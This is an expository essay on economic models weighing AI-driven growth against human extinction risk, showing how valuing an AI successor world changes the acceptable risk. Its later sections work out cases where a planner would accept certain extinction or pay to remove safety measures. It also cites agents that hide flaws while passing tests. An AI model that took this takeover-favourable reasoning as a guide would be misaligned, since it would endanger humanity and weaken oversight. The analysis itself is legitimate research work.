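# How the value assigned to an AI successor world changes how much AI risk to accept

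## Growth-versus-risk models and why they score extinction as zero

Advanced AI might make people far richer, and it might also kill everyone. Since about 2023, a handful of economists have built models that weigh these outcomes against each other to calculate how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. Their answers range from practically none to more than nine in ten. Much of the spread comes from one assumption about how much people gain from extra consumption once they are rich.

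A growth-versus-risk model requires a value for the world after extinction, and that value is almost always zero. Hardly anyone would object to this for an asteroid strike. AI differs because the machines that caused the extinction could outlast it and keep an economy going, perhaps one whose members have lives that matter to them. If that world has positive value, extinction by AI is a smaller loss than the models assume, so the acceptable risk is higher, whereas a negative value would make it lower.

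### The planner's scale

The standard treatment is *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption growth to 10% a year, compared with the roughly 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but that carries some chance of killing everyone. The growth figure is deliberately generous to AI, and Jones calls the yearly risks he tries out "completely made up". In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

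Jones suspects that an AI able to transform the economy is also the kind that could get out of control. "Maybe those two things go together," Jones says in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

These models assume that policy is chosen by a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who adds up everyone's welfare in each possible future, weights each total by its probability and picks the policy with the highest expected total. No such planner exists, and Jones points out in the SIEPR article that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person does. The planner serves as a benchmark, showing which policy follows from consistently applying a given set of values.

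The planner also discounts, meaning that a year of welfare counts for less the later it comes. At 3% a year, a good year 50 years from now has a bit over a fifth of the weight of the same year today. Houlden's (2024) summary and extension of Jones's paper for non-economists, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, gives 2% and 3.5% as rates that the US and British governments have endorsed. Houlden also notes that a planner who discounts at 1% behaves just like one who doesn't discount but expects a 1% chance each year that something other than AI ends the world.

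Then there is the matter of turning consumption into welfare. Jones uses the function that most macroeconomists use, known as constant relative risk aversion or CRRA:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is a person's consumption, u(c) is the welfare that person gets from a year of it, and ū is a constant that shifts the whole curve up or down. The curvature γ (gamma) sets how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as c grows, so welfare rises towards ū but never exceeds it. If today's average American consumption is 1 and γ = 2, Jones's calibration gives u = 7 − 1/c. Welfare is then 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, 6.9 if it rises tenfold, and 7 if it becomes infinite, so growth can improve a year of American life by at most a sixth. When γ = 1, welfare has no ceiling,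 and a large enough rise in consumption can justify almost any gamble.

The 6 in that example comes from data on what people will pay to stay alive. Jones defines the value of a year of life as

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c).

Dividing by u′(c), the welfare from one more unit of consumption, converts welfare into consumption, and dividing by c then converts that into years' worth of consumption. US policymakers value the life of an average American at around $10 million. A 40-year-old might have 40 years left, which makes each year worth $250,000, or about six times the $40,000 that Jones uses for yearly consumption per person. So v = 6 in the United States today, and for each γ Jones chooses the ū that gives this value.

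As people get richer, v(c) rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar. It rises in proportion to consumption when γ = 2, but only with the logarithm of consumption, and so very slowly, when γ = 1.

The models keep the ceiling ū fixed at today's value. Houlden passes on a reasonable objection from the economist Philip Trammell that new products may raise ū itself over time, since someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicines or electronics. If so, the models understate what AI could offer.

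### Jones's two models

In the first model society chooses how long to run the AI. Running it for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and leaves a probability of e^(−δT) that anyone is alive to enjoy it, where δ is the risk per year. Jones collapses time, so that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once and the survivors then live at the new level forever. A little more running gains g in consumption and costs δ·v(c), the chance of losing everything multiplied by what a year of life is worth. The planner therefore switches the AI off when

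v(c) = g/δ.

The discount rate and the population size cancel out because they scale the gain and the loss equally. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the AI runs until the value of a year of life has risen from six years of consumption to ten. That rise takes 40 years of growth at γ = 1 and four and a half at γ = 2.

The second model asks for a yes or a no. Society either adopts the AI for good, facing a single chance δ that every human dies at the outset, or never adopts it. (Jones reuses the letter δ, which is now a one-time probability and no longer a rate per year.) Time runs normally here: people are born at rate b and die at rate m, consumption grows year by year, and the planner adds up the discounted welfare of everyone alive. Call the future without the risky AI the no-AI world and its total value V_0. Call the future in which people build the AI, survive and gain from it the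 aligned-AI world, with total value V_A. The planner says yes if

(1 − δ)·V_A > V_0,

so the risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which the AI is still worth having, is

δ_0 = 1 − V_0/V_A.

Jones sets ρ − b, the discount rate less the birth rate, at 1% and the death rate at 1%, so the effective discount rate is 2%. At γ = 2, a person-sized share of humanity living at the ceiling of 7 forever would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. Real life falls short of the ceiling, and growth shrinks the shortfall over time. With ordinary growth of 2%, the shortfall adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, so V_0 = 325. With 10% growth, it adds up to 1/(0.02 + 0.10), or about 8, so V_A is about 342. The cutoff is 1 − 325/342, just under 5%. It is low because AI removes two thirds of a shortfall that is only 7% of the 350 under ordinary growth.

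Jones reports these cutoffs for different curvatures and different AIs. In the singularity columns consumption becomes infinite on the day people adopt the AI.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

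Going from 10% growth to infinite consumption hardly matters once welfare has a ceiling. Halving the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, matters enormously: at γ = 2 the cutoff goes from 4.9% to 29%. Jones's explanation is that longer lives and extinction risk come "in the same units". Both change how many years people live, and extra years do not run into the ceiling the way extra consumption does. (How far the planner discounts matters too, and can push the cutoff either way.)

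These figures come from the 2023 working paper. Houlden describes a later version of the second model in which individuals discount their own futures at one rate and the planner discounts future generations at another. When welfare has a ceiling and lifespans double, the cutoffs in that version are near 25%, so the broad pattern still holds.

### Where the zero comes in

The planner's inequality in the second model has only one term on the AI side, although adopting the AI has two possible outcomes. Written out in full it would be

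(1 − δ)·V_A + δ·0 > V_0.

Two separate steps produce that zero. Early in the paper, Jones sets the utility of a dead person to zero and calls this "a free normalization", adding that any other value would have worked. Jones later assumes that with probability δ "every human dies". The planner adds up the welfare of living humans, so the sum stops when none are left.

Jones is right about the first step. A welfare scale has no natural zero point, and only the difference in value between being alive and being dead affects a choice. The 10-million-dollar figure sets that difference. If we add a constant K to the value of every outcome, including extinction, the AI side of the inequality becomes (1 − δ)(V_A + K) + δK, which equals (1 − δ)V_A + K. The other side becomes V_0 + K. The K cancels, so the planner makes the same decision.

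The second step, scoring the whole world after humanity at zero, is a claim about that world, and it could be false. Scoring a dead person at zero is a convention, but once death is 0 and a year of average American life is 6, the scale is fixed, and anything else has to take whatever value it has on that scale. Similarly, choosing to call the freezing point of water zero doesn't let anyone assume that the temperature of Mars is zero. Suppose AI systems carry on after the last human has died and their world has some value X. X appears only in the extinction branch, so it doesn't cancel, and leaving it out amounts to assuming that X = 0.

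Jones never argues for the claim. It seems to come from the model's method, which economists developed to value small changes in an individual's risk of dying. The model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. Near the end of the paper, Jones notes that many people feel the two are not alike and that this could justify lower cutoffs. That remark concerns what extinction destroys beyond the lives of the people then alive. An individual's risk of death doesn't capture that loss, and it doesn't capture the value of what might exist afterwards either.

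Scoring extinction as zero is easier to defend if the model counts only selfish preferences. In the 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones asks how much a purely selfish person would pay to lower the risk, and finds an optimum of 15.8% of GDP at the baseline settings. Dead people get nothing from what AI does after their deaths, so someone who cares only about their own remaining years can fairly score it at zero. But the paper also includes a term for the value of future generations, W_F, which Jones sets to zero in the baseline and raises in some variants. W_F appears only in the branch where humans survive, so a positive value counts future humans but not AI successors. Someone who already values beings who do not exist yet needs a further reason to count only the human ones.

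### The same step in other models

Growiec and Prettner (2026) state in *The Economics of p(doom)* that they judge AI futures from a "human-centric social welfare perspective". They sort those futures with four questions. Does transformative AI arrive, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people? Does it take over the important decisions? Are its goals misaligned with human flourishing? If its goals start out aligned, does it fail to correct them when circumstances change? With p1 to p4 as the probabilities of yes at each stage, the probability of doom is p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4.

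Their utility function is also CRRA, with θ in place of γ, and they measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum at which utility is exactly zero. They explain that they need utility to stay non-negative because they assume it "drops to zero" at death. For immediate extinction under a misaligned AI, the value of going ahead is then

W_C = p3·0 + (1 − p3)·W_A,

where W_A is welfare under a well-aligned AI. The zero that Jones leaves implicit is there on the page. The planner compares W_C with welfare in a world that goes on growing at 1.75% a year.

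At curvature 1.5, with 3% discounting and AI-driven growth of 30% a year, the planner accepts a probability of misalignment of at most 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner give this figure in their discussion, although one sentence of their text prints it as "0.0028%". The limit falls to about one in 87,000 at curvature 2 and rises to 45% with logarithmic utility. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner accepts the AI only when humanity gets at least 196 years first. If the danger grows steadily with consumption, the planner never accepts the AI. If nobody can stop the AI, a planner with logarithmic utility would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

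Most of the gap between 0.28% and Jones's cutoffs seems to come from the value of a year of life, rather than from curvature or discounting. Solving Growiec and Prettner's formula backwards from 0.0028 gives a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum. At curvature 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones. Using Jones's 6 with Growiec and Prettner's growth rates, discounting and curvature raises the cutoff to roughly 16%. (These results are calculated from the published formulas and appear in neither paper.) Quoting 0.28% as what a "realistic" degree of risk aversion implies could therefore mislead, because the figure also depends on a value of human life far above the one that governments use.

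This paper is especially relevant because it describes in detail the world that it scores at zero. Growiec and Prettner define a technological singularity as a state in which the economy and civilization no longer need human input. In the first of their five failure modes, an AI indifferent to people maximizes a discounted stream of utility u(C†), subject to the same budget constraint that a human economy would face. C† is a good that has value for the AI but not for people, with paperclips as the cartoon example. So the model already contains an economy that runs, invests and grows after everyone is dead. The stream of u(C†) need not be welfare in any morally interesting sense, and Growiec and Prettner stress that the scenario doesn't require the AI to be conscious, though it doesn't rule that out. They consider three ways for a planner to add up welfare, using the total, the average or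 the position of the worst-off, and all three count only humans.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner build the zero into their definition of existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines whether speeding up technology in general makes humanity more or less likely to eventually destroy itself. It defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or "an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare", and notes that its utility function implicitly sets the utility of death to 0. In slides for a January 2025 talk, they define it as a catastrophe that kills everyone or similarly sets "global welfare to ∼0" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025). The second definition refers to global welfare rather than human welfare, and the two are the same only if nothing non-human has welfare.

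For most of the dangers they have in mind, such as nuclear war or engineered pathogens, the difference is small (leaving animals aside). But their model gives all technological dangers one shared hazard rate and one shared aftermath. At each moment the planner gives up consumption for safety until the loss from giving up more equals the harm it prevents, which is proportional to the whole remaining value of human civilization. If one kind of catastrophe left a valuable world behind, less would be at stake, and a planner would want to guard against it somewhat less than against the others, but a single hazard rate can't represent that distinction.

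*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which studies two developers racing to deploy human-level AI, leaves the loss from catastrophe as a free quantity D, whereas some models in this area fix it in advance. A planner in this model deploys only when the prize exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, where I is the cost of deploying and π is the chance that deployment goes safely. D is doubled because both developers suffer the loss. A lower D could represent a catastrophe that leaves something good behind, but D measures what the two developers lose, and the formula has no separate term for what anyone else might gain.

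### The successor world

The successor world is a future in which humans are extinct and AI systems continue a civilization. V_S is its total value, measured on the same scale as V_0 and V_A. The models above all set V_S = 0, some explicitly and others by counting only human lives.

An earlier paper by Growiec and Prettner, *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which covers outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Machines that people built on Earth could well count as such life. On that reading, whether human extinction is an existential catastrophe depends on what the machines do next.

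Human survival under the rule of a misaligned AI is a different case, because the sum still includes living people, whose welfare could be high, low or negative. An AI could also kill everyone and then break down, leaving no successor civilization, and zero seems about right for that outcome.

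## Accepting or refusing a one-time risk

To give the successor world a place in Jones's yes-or-no choice, we replace the zero in the extinction branch with V_S. The planner then builds the AI if

(1 − δ)·V_A + δ·V_S ≥ V_0,

where δ is now the one-time probability that humans die out and AI systems carry on without them. Collecting the terms in δ gives V_A − δ·(V_A − V_S) ≥ V_0, and hence

δ·(V_A − V_S) ≤ V_A − V_0.

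The right-hand side is the gain from an AI that works as intended. The left-hand side is the loss if it doesn't, multiplied by the chance of that happening. As long as the aligned-AI world is better than the successor world, we can divide by the difference between them to get the risk cutoff:

δ* = (V_A − V_0) / (V_A − V_S).

With Jones's numbers for γ = 2, V_0 is 325 and V_A is about 342, so a well-behaved AI adds about 17. If extinction leaves nothing of value, the loss from a catastrophe is 342 and the cutoff is 17/342, or 4.9%. If it leaves a successor world worth 171, the loss is only 171 and the cutoff doubles to 9.8%.

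When V_A is positive, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by V_A gives a handier version. The top becomes 1 − V_0/V_A, which is δ_0, the cutoff with a worthless successor. The bottom becomes 1 − r, where r = V_S/V_A is the successor ratio. So

δ* = δ_0 / (1 − r).

Neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner include a successor ratio, so every cutoff below for a nonzero r is a new calculation from their formulas.

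### Effective risk

Multiplying both sides by 1 − r turns the rule into δ·(1 − r) ≤ δ_0. The left side is the effective risk, the probability of catastrophe times the share of value lost if it happens. Changing the successor's value therefore has the same effect as rescaling the probability. A planner who faces a 10% risk and thinks the successor world half as good as the aligned-AI world makes the same choice as one who faces a 5% risk and values extinction at zero.

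This works because the planner cares only about expected value. A successor world with r = 0.5 is worth the same to the planner as an even chance of the aligned-AI world or an empty one. A catastrophe that leads to that successor world is therefore as bad as a 50% chance of a catastrophe that leaves the world empty.

When r is negative, the effective risk is larger than the real one. At r = −1 it is twice as large, and at r = −9 a 20% chance of catastrophe becomes an effective risk of 200%. The effective risk can exceed 100% because it is not a probability. The expected value of building the AI is V_A multiplied by one minus the effective risk, so when the effective risk is above 100%, building is worse on average than having no world at all.

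A person's willingness to build AI therefore doesn't reveal how high they think the risk is. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and r at 0.75 will accept and refuse the same AIs as someone who puts the risk at 5% and r at zero.

The rescaling also depends on how often a catastrophe leaves a successor civilization at all. If in half of catastrophes the machines break down soon after the last human dies, and those cases are worth zero, then the r to use is half the r of a successor world that lasts. This changes the cutoff a lot when the successor is good. At γ = 2, a successor with r = 0.9 would raise the cutoff from 4.9% to 49% if every catastrophe produced it, but only to 8.9% if half did.

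Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which asks whether to work on avoiding catastrophe or on improving the future that follows, applies similar reasoning. It argues that preventing human extinction is worth less than people commonly think if other life would take our place, and says that another species on Earth would more likely than not build a civilization eventually. In that case, the loss from extinction is only the difference in value between our future and the replacement's.

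Even so, Forethought's main formula for the expected value of the future follows the usual practice of assigning zero value to futures where we don't survive. The paper concedes that, from many perspectives, a misaligned AI takeover is "very unlikely to have literally 0 value", so it redefines survival. A future counts as a failure only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where 100% is roughly the best feasible future. A takeover with a better outcome than that counts as survival, and its value is included in the average for surviving futures.

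This is consistent, and the rounding changes the result little. Suppose the aligned-AI world were worth only 1% of the best feasible future, the lowest average that Forethought tries for surviving futures. A successor world that just qualified as "near zero" would then have r = 0.1, which would raise a cutoff of 4.9% to only 5.4%. But the formula can't give a cutoff for human extinction, because it puts a mediocre human future and a decent machine one in the same term.

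### The published cutoffs, recalculated

The first four columns below start from Jones's cutoffs for an AI that raises growth to 10% a year. The last column starts from the 0.28% cutoff that Growiec and Prettner find for 30% growth, 3% discounting and a curvature of 1.5. Giving the successor world a value of V_S changes the term p3·0 in their model to p3·V_S. Their rule that utility can't be negative applies only to human consumption, so the algebra allows V_S to be negative.

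| Successor ratio r | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 | γ = 2, death rate halved | γ = 1.5, 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 3.5% | 0.49% | 0.19% | 2.9% | 0.028% |
| −1 | 17.5% | 2.45% | 0.95% | 14.5% | 0.14% |
| 0 (as published) | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% | 29% | 0.28% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 9.8% | 3.8% | 58% | 0.56% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 49% | 19% | 100% | 2.8% |
| Break-even r | 0.65 | 0.951 | 0.981 | 0.71 | 0.997 |

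Each row multiplies the published cutoff by a single factor: 0.1 at r = −9, 0.5 at r = −1, 2 at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.9. The table caps results at 100%. The bottom row gives the break-even r, at which the cutoff reaches 100%.

A given risk δ becomes acceptable once the successor world's value, as a fraction of the aligned-AI world's, reaches r = 1 − δ_0/δ. Take a 10% risk, the higher of the two medians in the survey of AI researchers that Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending cites. The successor world has to be worth at least 51% of the aligned-AI world at γ = 2, at least 81% at γ = 3, and at least 97% on Growiec and Prettner's numbers. At γ = 1.01, the planner would accept a 10% risk even with r = −2.5, meaning a successor world two and a half times as bad as the aligned-AI world is good. With a 5% risk and γ = 2, the planner is almost indifferent when the successor world is worth nothing,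 and would accept the risk if it were worth 2 or 3% of the aligned-AI world.

Across a row, the same r can represent successor worlds of different value, because r is measured relative to V_A. Halving the death rate raises V_A from 342 to about 458, while V_0 stays at 325. The break-even ratios of 0.951 and 0.71 therefore both describe a successor world worth 325. A successor world worth 171 has r = 0.5 and a cutoff of 9.8% with ordinary lifespans, and r = 0.37 and a cutoff of 46% with doubled ones.

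The same factor applies to a catastrophe that is certain but comes late. Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts one only if it is delayed by about 196 years. At a 3% discount rate, a loss that far off has e^(−0.03·196), or 0.28%, of its present weight. This closely matches the cutoff for immediate extinction because people are practically at the utility ceiling by then. Each halving of the loss allows the weight to double, which shortens the required delay by about 23 years. If a successor world worth half as much as the human one (r = 0.5) takes over, the delay therefore falls to about 173 years. It is 119 years at r = 0.9 and 219 years at r = −1.

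### From a terrible successor to one better than a human future

We can follow the planner's behaviour as V_S rises, using the γ = 2 values of 325 for the no-AI world and 342 for the aligned-AI world.

When V_S is negative, the planner has a lower cutoff than Jones's planner but still accepts some risks, because a gain of 17 outweighs a small enough probability of any finitely bad successor world. The cutoff is the published 4.9% when V_S is 0, and it rises to 100% as V_S rises to 325.

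At 325, the successor world is exactly as good as the no-AI world. Building the AI then can't turn out worse than not building it and may turn out better, so the planner accepts any risk, including certain extinction. This happens once the ratio r reaches V_0/V_A, which equals 1 − δ_0. The break-even row of the table comes from this formula. To break even, the successor world only has to be as good as what people would have had without the risky AI, even if it is worse than the aligned-AI world.

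A planner who would accept any level of risk can still prefer less of it. With V_S at 330, the planner builds AI whatever the risk, but would still rather have a safe AI, which is worth 342. Cutting the risk by ten percentage points is worth about 1.2 on this scale, compared with 34 if extinction leaves nothing of value. A planner in this range would never support a ban but would still spend a little on safety.

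Above 342 the preference reverses. The successor world is the best of the three, so the expected value of building rises with the probability of catastrophe. Between two AIs that differ only in how likely they are to kill everyone, the planner chooses the deadlier one, and would pay to have safety measures removed. At r = 2 and γ = 2 every risk is acceptable, even though the formula gives a cutoff of −4.9%. Dividing by the negative number V_A − V_S flips the inequality, so the condition is δ ≥ −4.9%, which every probability satisfies. At r = 1 the formula divides by zero, because the planner gets the same value with or without a catastrophe and δ makes no difference.

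These conclusions assume that the planner counts only total welfare. The people the AI kills affect V_S only because their welfare no longer adds to the total. Someone who thinks killing eight billion people is wrong for reasons beyond the welfare they lose would have to subtract something from V_S, and would reach break-even later or not at all.

### Why tolerance climbs steeply and falls slowly

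At γ = 2, improving the successor from r = 0.8 to r = 0.9 raises the cutoff from about 24% to 49%. Improving it from r = 0 to r = 0.1 raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 5.4%, and worsening it from r = 0 to r = −0.1 lowers the cutoff to 4.4%. In general, the slope of the cutoff with respect to r is δ_0/(1 − r)², so the cutoff rises a hundred times as fast at r = 0.9 as at r = 0, and a hundredth as fast at r = −9.

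This is because the cutoff depends on the size of the gain relative to the loss, and r changes the loss. Near break-even the loss is small, so a slight improvement in the successor removes much of it. When the successor is already terrible, making it somewhat worse increases the loss by only a small fraction.

Some of this asymmetry comes from expressing the cutoff as a percentage. Written as "one in so many", the cutoff moves in equal steps: at γ = 2 the planner accepts one chance in 20.5 at r = 0, one in 41 at r = −1 and one in 61.5 at r = −2. Bad successors still matter despite the shallow slope, because r can fall far below −9, whereas any value above break-even gives the same decision to build.

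In cautious calibrations, the successor's value hardly affects the acceptable risk until the successor is nearly as good as the human future, because AI can add so little to welfare. At γ = 2, welfare today is already 6 out of a possible 7, so even if ordinary growth stopped tomorrow, the no-AI world would still be worth six sevenths of the best that any amount of consumption could provide. The break-even r therefore can't fall below 0.857 unless AI also lengthens lives. Jones's formula for the singularity has this structure. At γ = 2, its cutoff is 1/7 times 1/2, or 7.1%. The 1/7 is the share of the maximum welfare that people haven't yet reached, and the 1/2 is there because ordinary growth would deliver half of the remaining gain anyway, after discounting.

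For a 50% risk to be acceptable, r must be at least 0.90 at γ = 2, 0.96 at γ = 3 and 0.994 with Growiec and Prettner's numbers. The minimum falls to 0.42 at γ = 2 if death rates are halved, and to 0.30 at γ = 1.01. The extreme case is a singularity at γ = 1.01, where the published cutoff is 93.4% and a successor worth 7% of the aligned-AI world removes the limit.

If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones, Growiec and Prettner's break-even r falls from 0.997 to 0.84, and their cutoff for acceptable risk rises to about 16%. At curvature 2, their cutoff is much lower, at one in 87,000, and a successor world nine tenths as good as the aligned-AI world would raise it only to about one in 8,700.

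### When the ratio fails

The ratio r is convenient, but the choice depends on the differences in the original formula. In the γ = 2 example with V_S = 171, adding 100 to the value of all three worlds raises r from 0.5 to 0.61 and lowers δ_0 from 4.9% to 3.8%. The two changes cancel, so δ* is still 9.8% and the decision is the same. The ratio r therefore has a meaning only once the zero point is fixed, and the models here assign zero to an empty world.

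Forethought's paper has this problem because it defines value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. If aliens would otherwise have settled our region of space and used it well, then worthless machines that spread from Earth and crowd them out have a very negative value, even though the machines feel nothing. For comparisons with AI takeover, the paper therefore moves the zero to a takeover by non-sentient machines with some pointless goal. Moving the zero changes every ratio between values, but a planner who compares only differences in value makes the same decision with either zero.

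If V_A is zero, as it could be for someone who thinks the good and bad in a human future cancel out, r is undefined, but the difference formula still works. With V_0 = −30, V_A = 0 and V_S = −60, the gain from a well-behaved AI (V_A − V_0) is 30 and the loss from a catastrophe (V_A − V_S) is 60, so the cutoff is 30/60, or 50%.

If V_A is negative, r is still defined, but a value above 1 means that the successor world is worse than the aligned-AI world. With V_0 = −50, V_A = −20 and V_S = −100, the cutoff is 30/80, or 37.5%. The ratio r is 5 because the successor world is five times as bad as the aligned-AI world. δ_0 is −150%, which can't be a probability. Dividing −1.5 by 1 − 5 still gives the correct cutoff of 37.5%, but the rule that r above 1 means preferring the catastrophe gets the preference backwards in this case.

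Infinite values cause a different failure. At a curvature of 0.7 and 3% discounting, Growiec and Prettner's V_A is infinite whenever AI-driven growth is 10% or more, and the planner builds at any risk short of certainty. A finite successor value, good or bad, then makes no difference, because r is zero whatever V_S is. In some of their other cases V_0 is infinite too, and they report that the planner can't compare the options. Jones similarly finds that any risk of a singularity except sure annihilation is acceptable when γ is 1 or less. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1.

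### A published model that gives successors a weight

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) does contain a parameter for the successor's value, though it doesn't use it to calculate a cutoff. The paper describes an economy in which AI agents do more and more of the work while people become less able to check it. Some of the unchecked work drifts away from what people wanted. The paper labels the volume of that work X_A, and it uses up resources that people could otherwise have consumed or invested. Total welfare is

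W = ∫ e^(−ρt)·[U(C_Y) + λ·V(X_A)] dt,

where ρ is the discount rate, C_Y is human consumption, V(X_A) is the utility of the AI civilization, and λ is an "identity parameter" between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, which the paper calls the parasite view, X_A is pure waste. At λ = 1, the successor view, AI systems are humanity's descendants and X_A is their legitimate consumption. Human consumption can then fall to nothing without making the outcome bad, provided V(X_A) is high enough.

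If humans no longer add anything to the sum, V_S in this model is λ times the discounted total of V(X_A). The successor ratio r is distinct from λ because it depends on how much AI welfare there is, as well as on how much each unit counts, which λ sets. A planner's r could be close to zero even with λ = 1 if the machines' lives contained little of value, and it could be above 1 with λ = 0.1 if there were enough machines.

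The model doesn't include a one-time gamble, because the agents drain resources from people gradually and there is no single moment at which everyone lives or dies. Since λ can't be negative, the model could represent a bad successor world only with a negative V, which neither of the paper's two named views covers. X_A is also an odd measure of a civilization's welfare. The paper's examples include software that passes its tests but hides a serious flaw, and a hedge fund that earns steady returns by piling up hidden risks. It isn't clear that either makes any human or machine better off. Using V(X_A) as the value of V_S would require working out which of the agents' activities are good for the agents themselves.

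*Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests that society might avoid choosing λ by using computing power to extend people's ability to check what AI does. Augmented humans and advanced agents might then come to share beliefs about the world, and perhaps some preferences. But the paper acknowledges that agreeing about physics doesn't guarantee wanting the same things, particularly when one side is far more capable than the other.

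## How long to run an AI that carries a yearly risk

If people can switch an AI off, they can take some of the growth and stop before the danger outweighs it, rather than adopt the AI for good or not at all. Jones's first model describes this choice. In it, g is the growth rate with the AI on, and δ is again a yearly risk.

In Jones's example of 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, a planner with log utility (γ = 1) runs the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold but carries a 33% chance that nobody survives. American GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870, and Markus' Academy (2023), a Princeton lecture series that hosted Jones, likens a 55-fold rise to the growth of the last 2,000 years. At γ = 2, the planner runs the AI for four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner never turns the AI on, even with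 log utility, because the ratio of growth to risk is then five, below today's v(c) of 6.

### The stopping rule with a successor

These results give the world after extinction a value of zero. We replace that zero with σ, the successor flow value, which is the yearly value of the successor world per human replaced. It is measured on the same scale, where a year of average American life today is worth 6. For example, σ is 3 if each human is replaced by one machine whose life is worth 3 a year, or by two machines whose lives are each worth 1.5 a year.

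After T years of use, humans are alive with probability e^(−δT) and consume c = e^(gT) times what they do today. Otherwise the machines have the world to themselves. Expected welfare, per person and per year, is

e^(−δT)·u(c) + (1 − e^(−δT))·σ,

which we can rearrange as

σ + e^(−δT)·(u(c) − σ).

In the second form, the planner gets σ whatever happens and gambles only with the difference between the human world and the successor world. Running the AI a little longer raises the welfare of surviving humans by g·u′(c)·c. It also costs δ times the difference, because that is what extinction would take away. The planner stops when the two are equal:

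(u(c) − σ) / (u′(c)·c) = g/δ.

When σ = 0, the left side is v(c), the value of a year of life, and this gives Jones's rule again. The discount rate and the population still cancel as long as σ stays constant over time and the planner discounts human and machine welfare at the same rate.

As a check, suppose γ = 2 and the successor is worth 6, as good as American life today. Under the rule, the AI should stop running when consumption reaches 11 times today's level. Humans then have a welfare of 6.91 a year, 0.91 more than the machines would have. Another year of growth would add about 0.009 to human welfare, which matches the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing 0.91.

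### How the running time responds

The table gives the optimal years of use and the total probability of extinction for 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk. The rows with a nonzero σ are new calculations from Jones's formulas.

| Successor flow value σ | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | never used | never used | never used |
| −1 | 30 years, 26% | 3.2 years, 3% | 1.7 years, 2% |
| 0 (as published) | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% | 2.4 years, 2% |
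| 3 | 70 years, 50% | 10 years, 10% | 5.5 years, 5% |
| 6 | 100 years, 63% | 24 years, 21% | 15 years, 14% |
| 7 | 110 years, 67% | no limit | no limit |

With log utility, the rule becomes 6 + log c − σ = 10, so the planner stops running the AI when log c reaches 4 + σ. At 10% growth, this takes 40 + 10σ years. Each one-unit increase in the successor's value, σ, adds ten years of use, however good or bad the successor already is.

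At γ = 2 the rule becomes (7 − σ)·c − 1 = 10, so the AI is used until consumption reaches 11/(7 − σ) times today's level. Each extra unit of σ has a larger effect as σ nears its ceiling of 7. Going from 0 to 1 adds about a year and a half of use, while going from 5 to 6 adds about seven years. The cutoff for a one-time risk behaves similarly.

At γ = 2, faster growth has little effect on the running time for a planner who scores extinction at zero. If the AI delivers 30% growth a year, this planner runs it for 5.0 years rather than 4.5. The difference is small because people reach the flat part of the utility curve sooner. With a successor worth 6, faster growth shortens the run from 24 years to about 11.

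### Whether to start at all

The planner turns the AI on only if the first moment of use is worth its risk. Consumption today is 1, so u(c) = 6 and u′(c)·c = 1 for every γ. The starting condition is therefore

σ > 6 − g/δ,

whatever the curvature. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, σ has to be above −4. A successor world would have to be quite bad, two thirds as bad as American life is good, before the planner refused the AI altogether. With a 2% yearly risk, σ has to be above +1. Jones's planner, for whom σ = 0, refuses in that case, but a planner who thinks the machines' world is worth a third or half of ours does not. With σ = 3 and a 2% yearly risk, use lasts 20 years with log utility and four years at γ = 2.

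Under the same condition, the highest yearly risk at which the planner will start is g/(6 − σ). This is 1.7% for a worthless successor (σ = 0), 3.3% at σ = 3 and 10% at σ = 5. The cutoff equals g/6 divided by 1 − σ/6, so it rises with σ/6 in the same way that the cutoff for a one-time risk rises with the successor ratio r.

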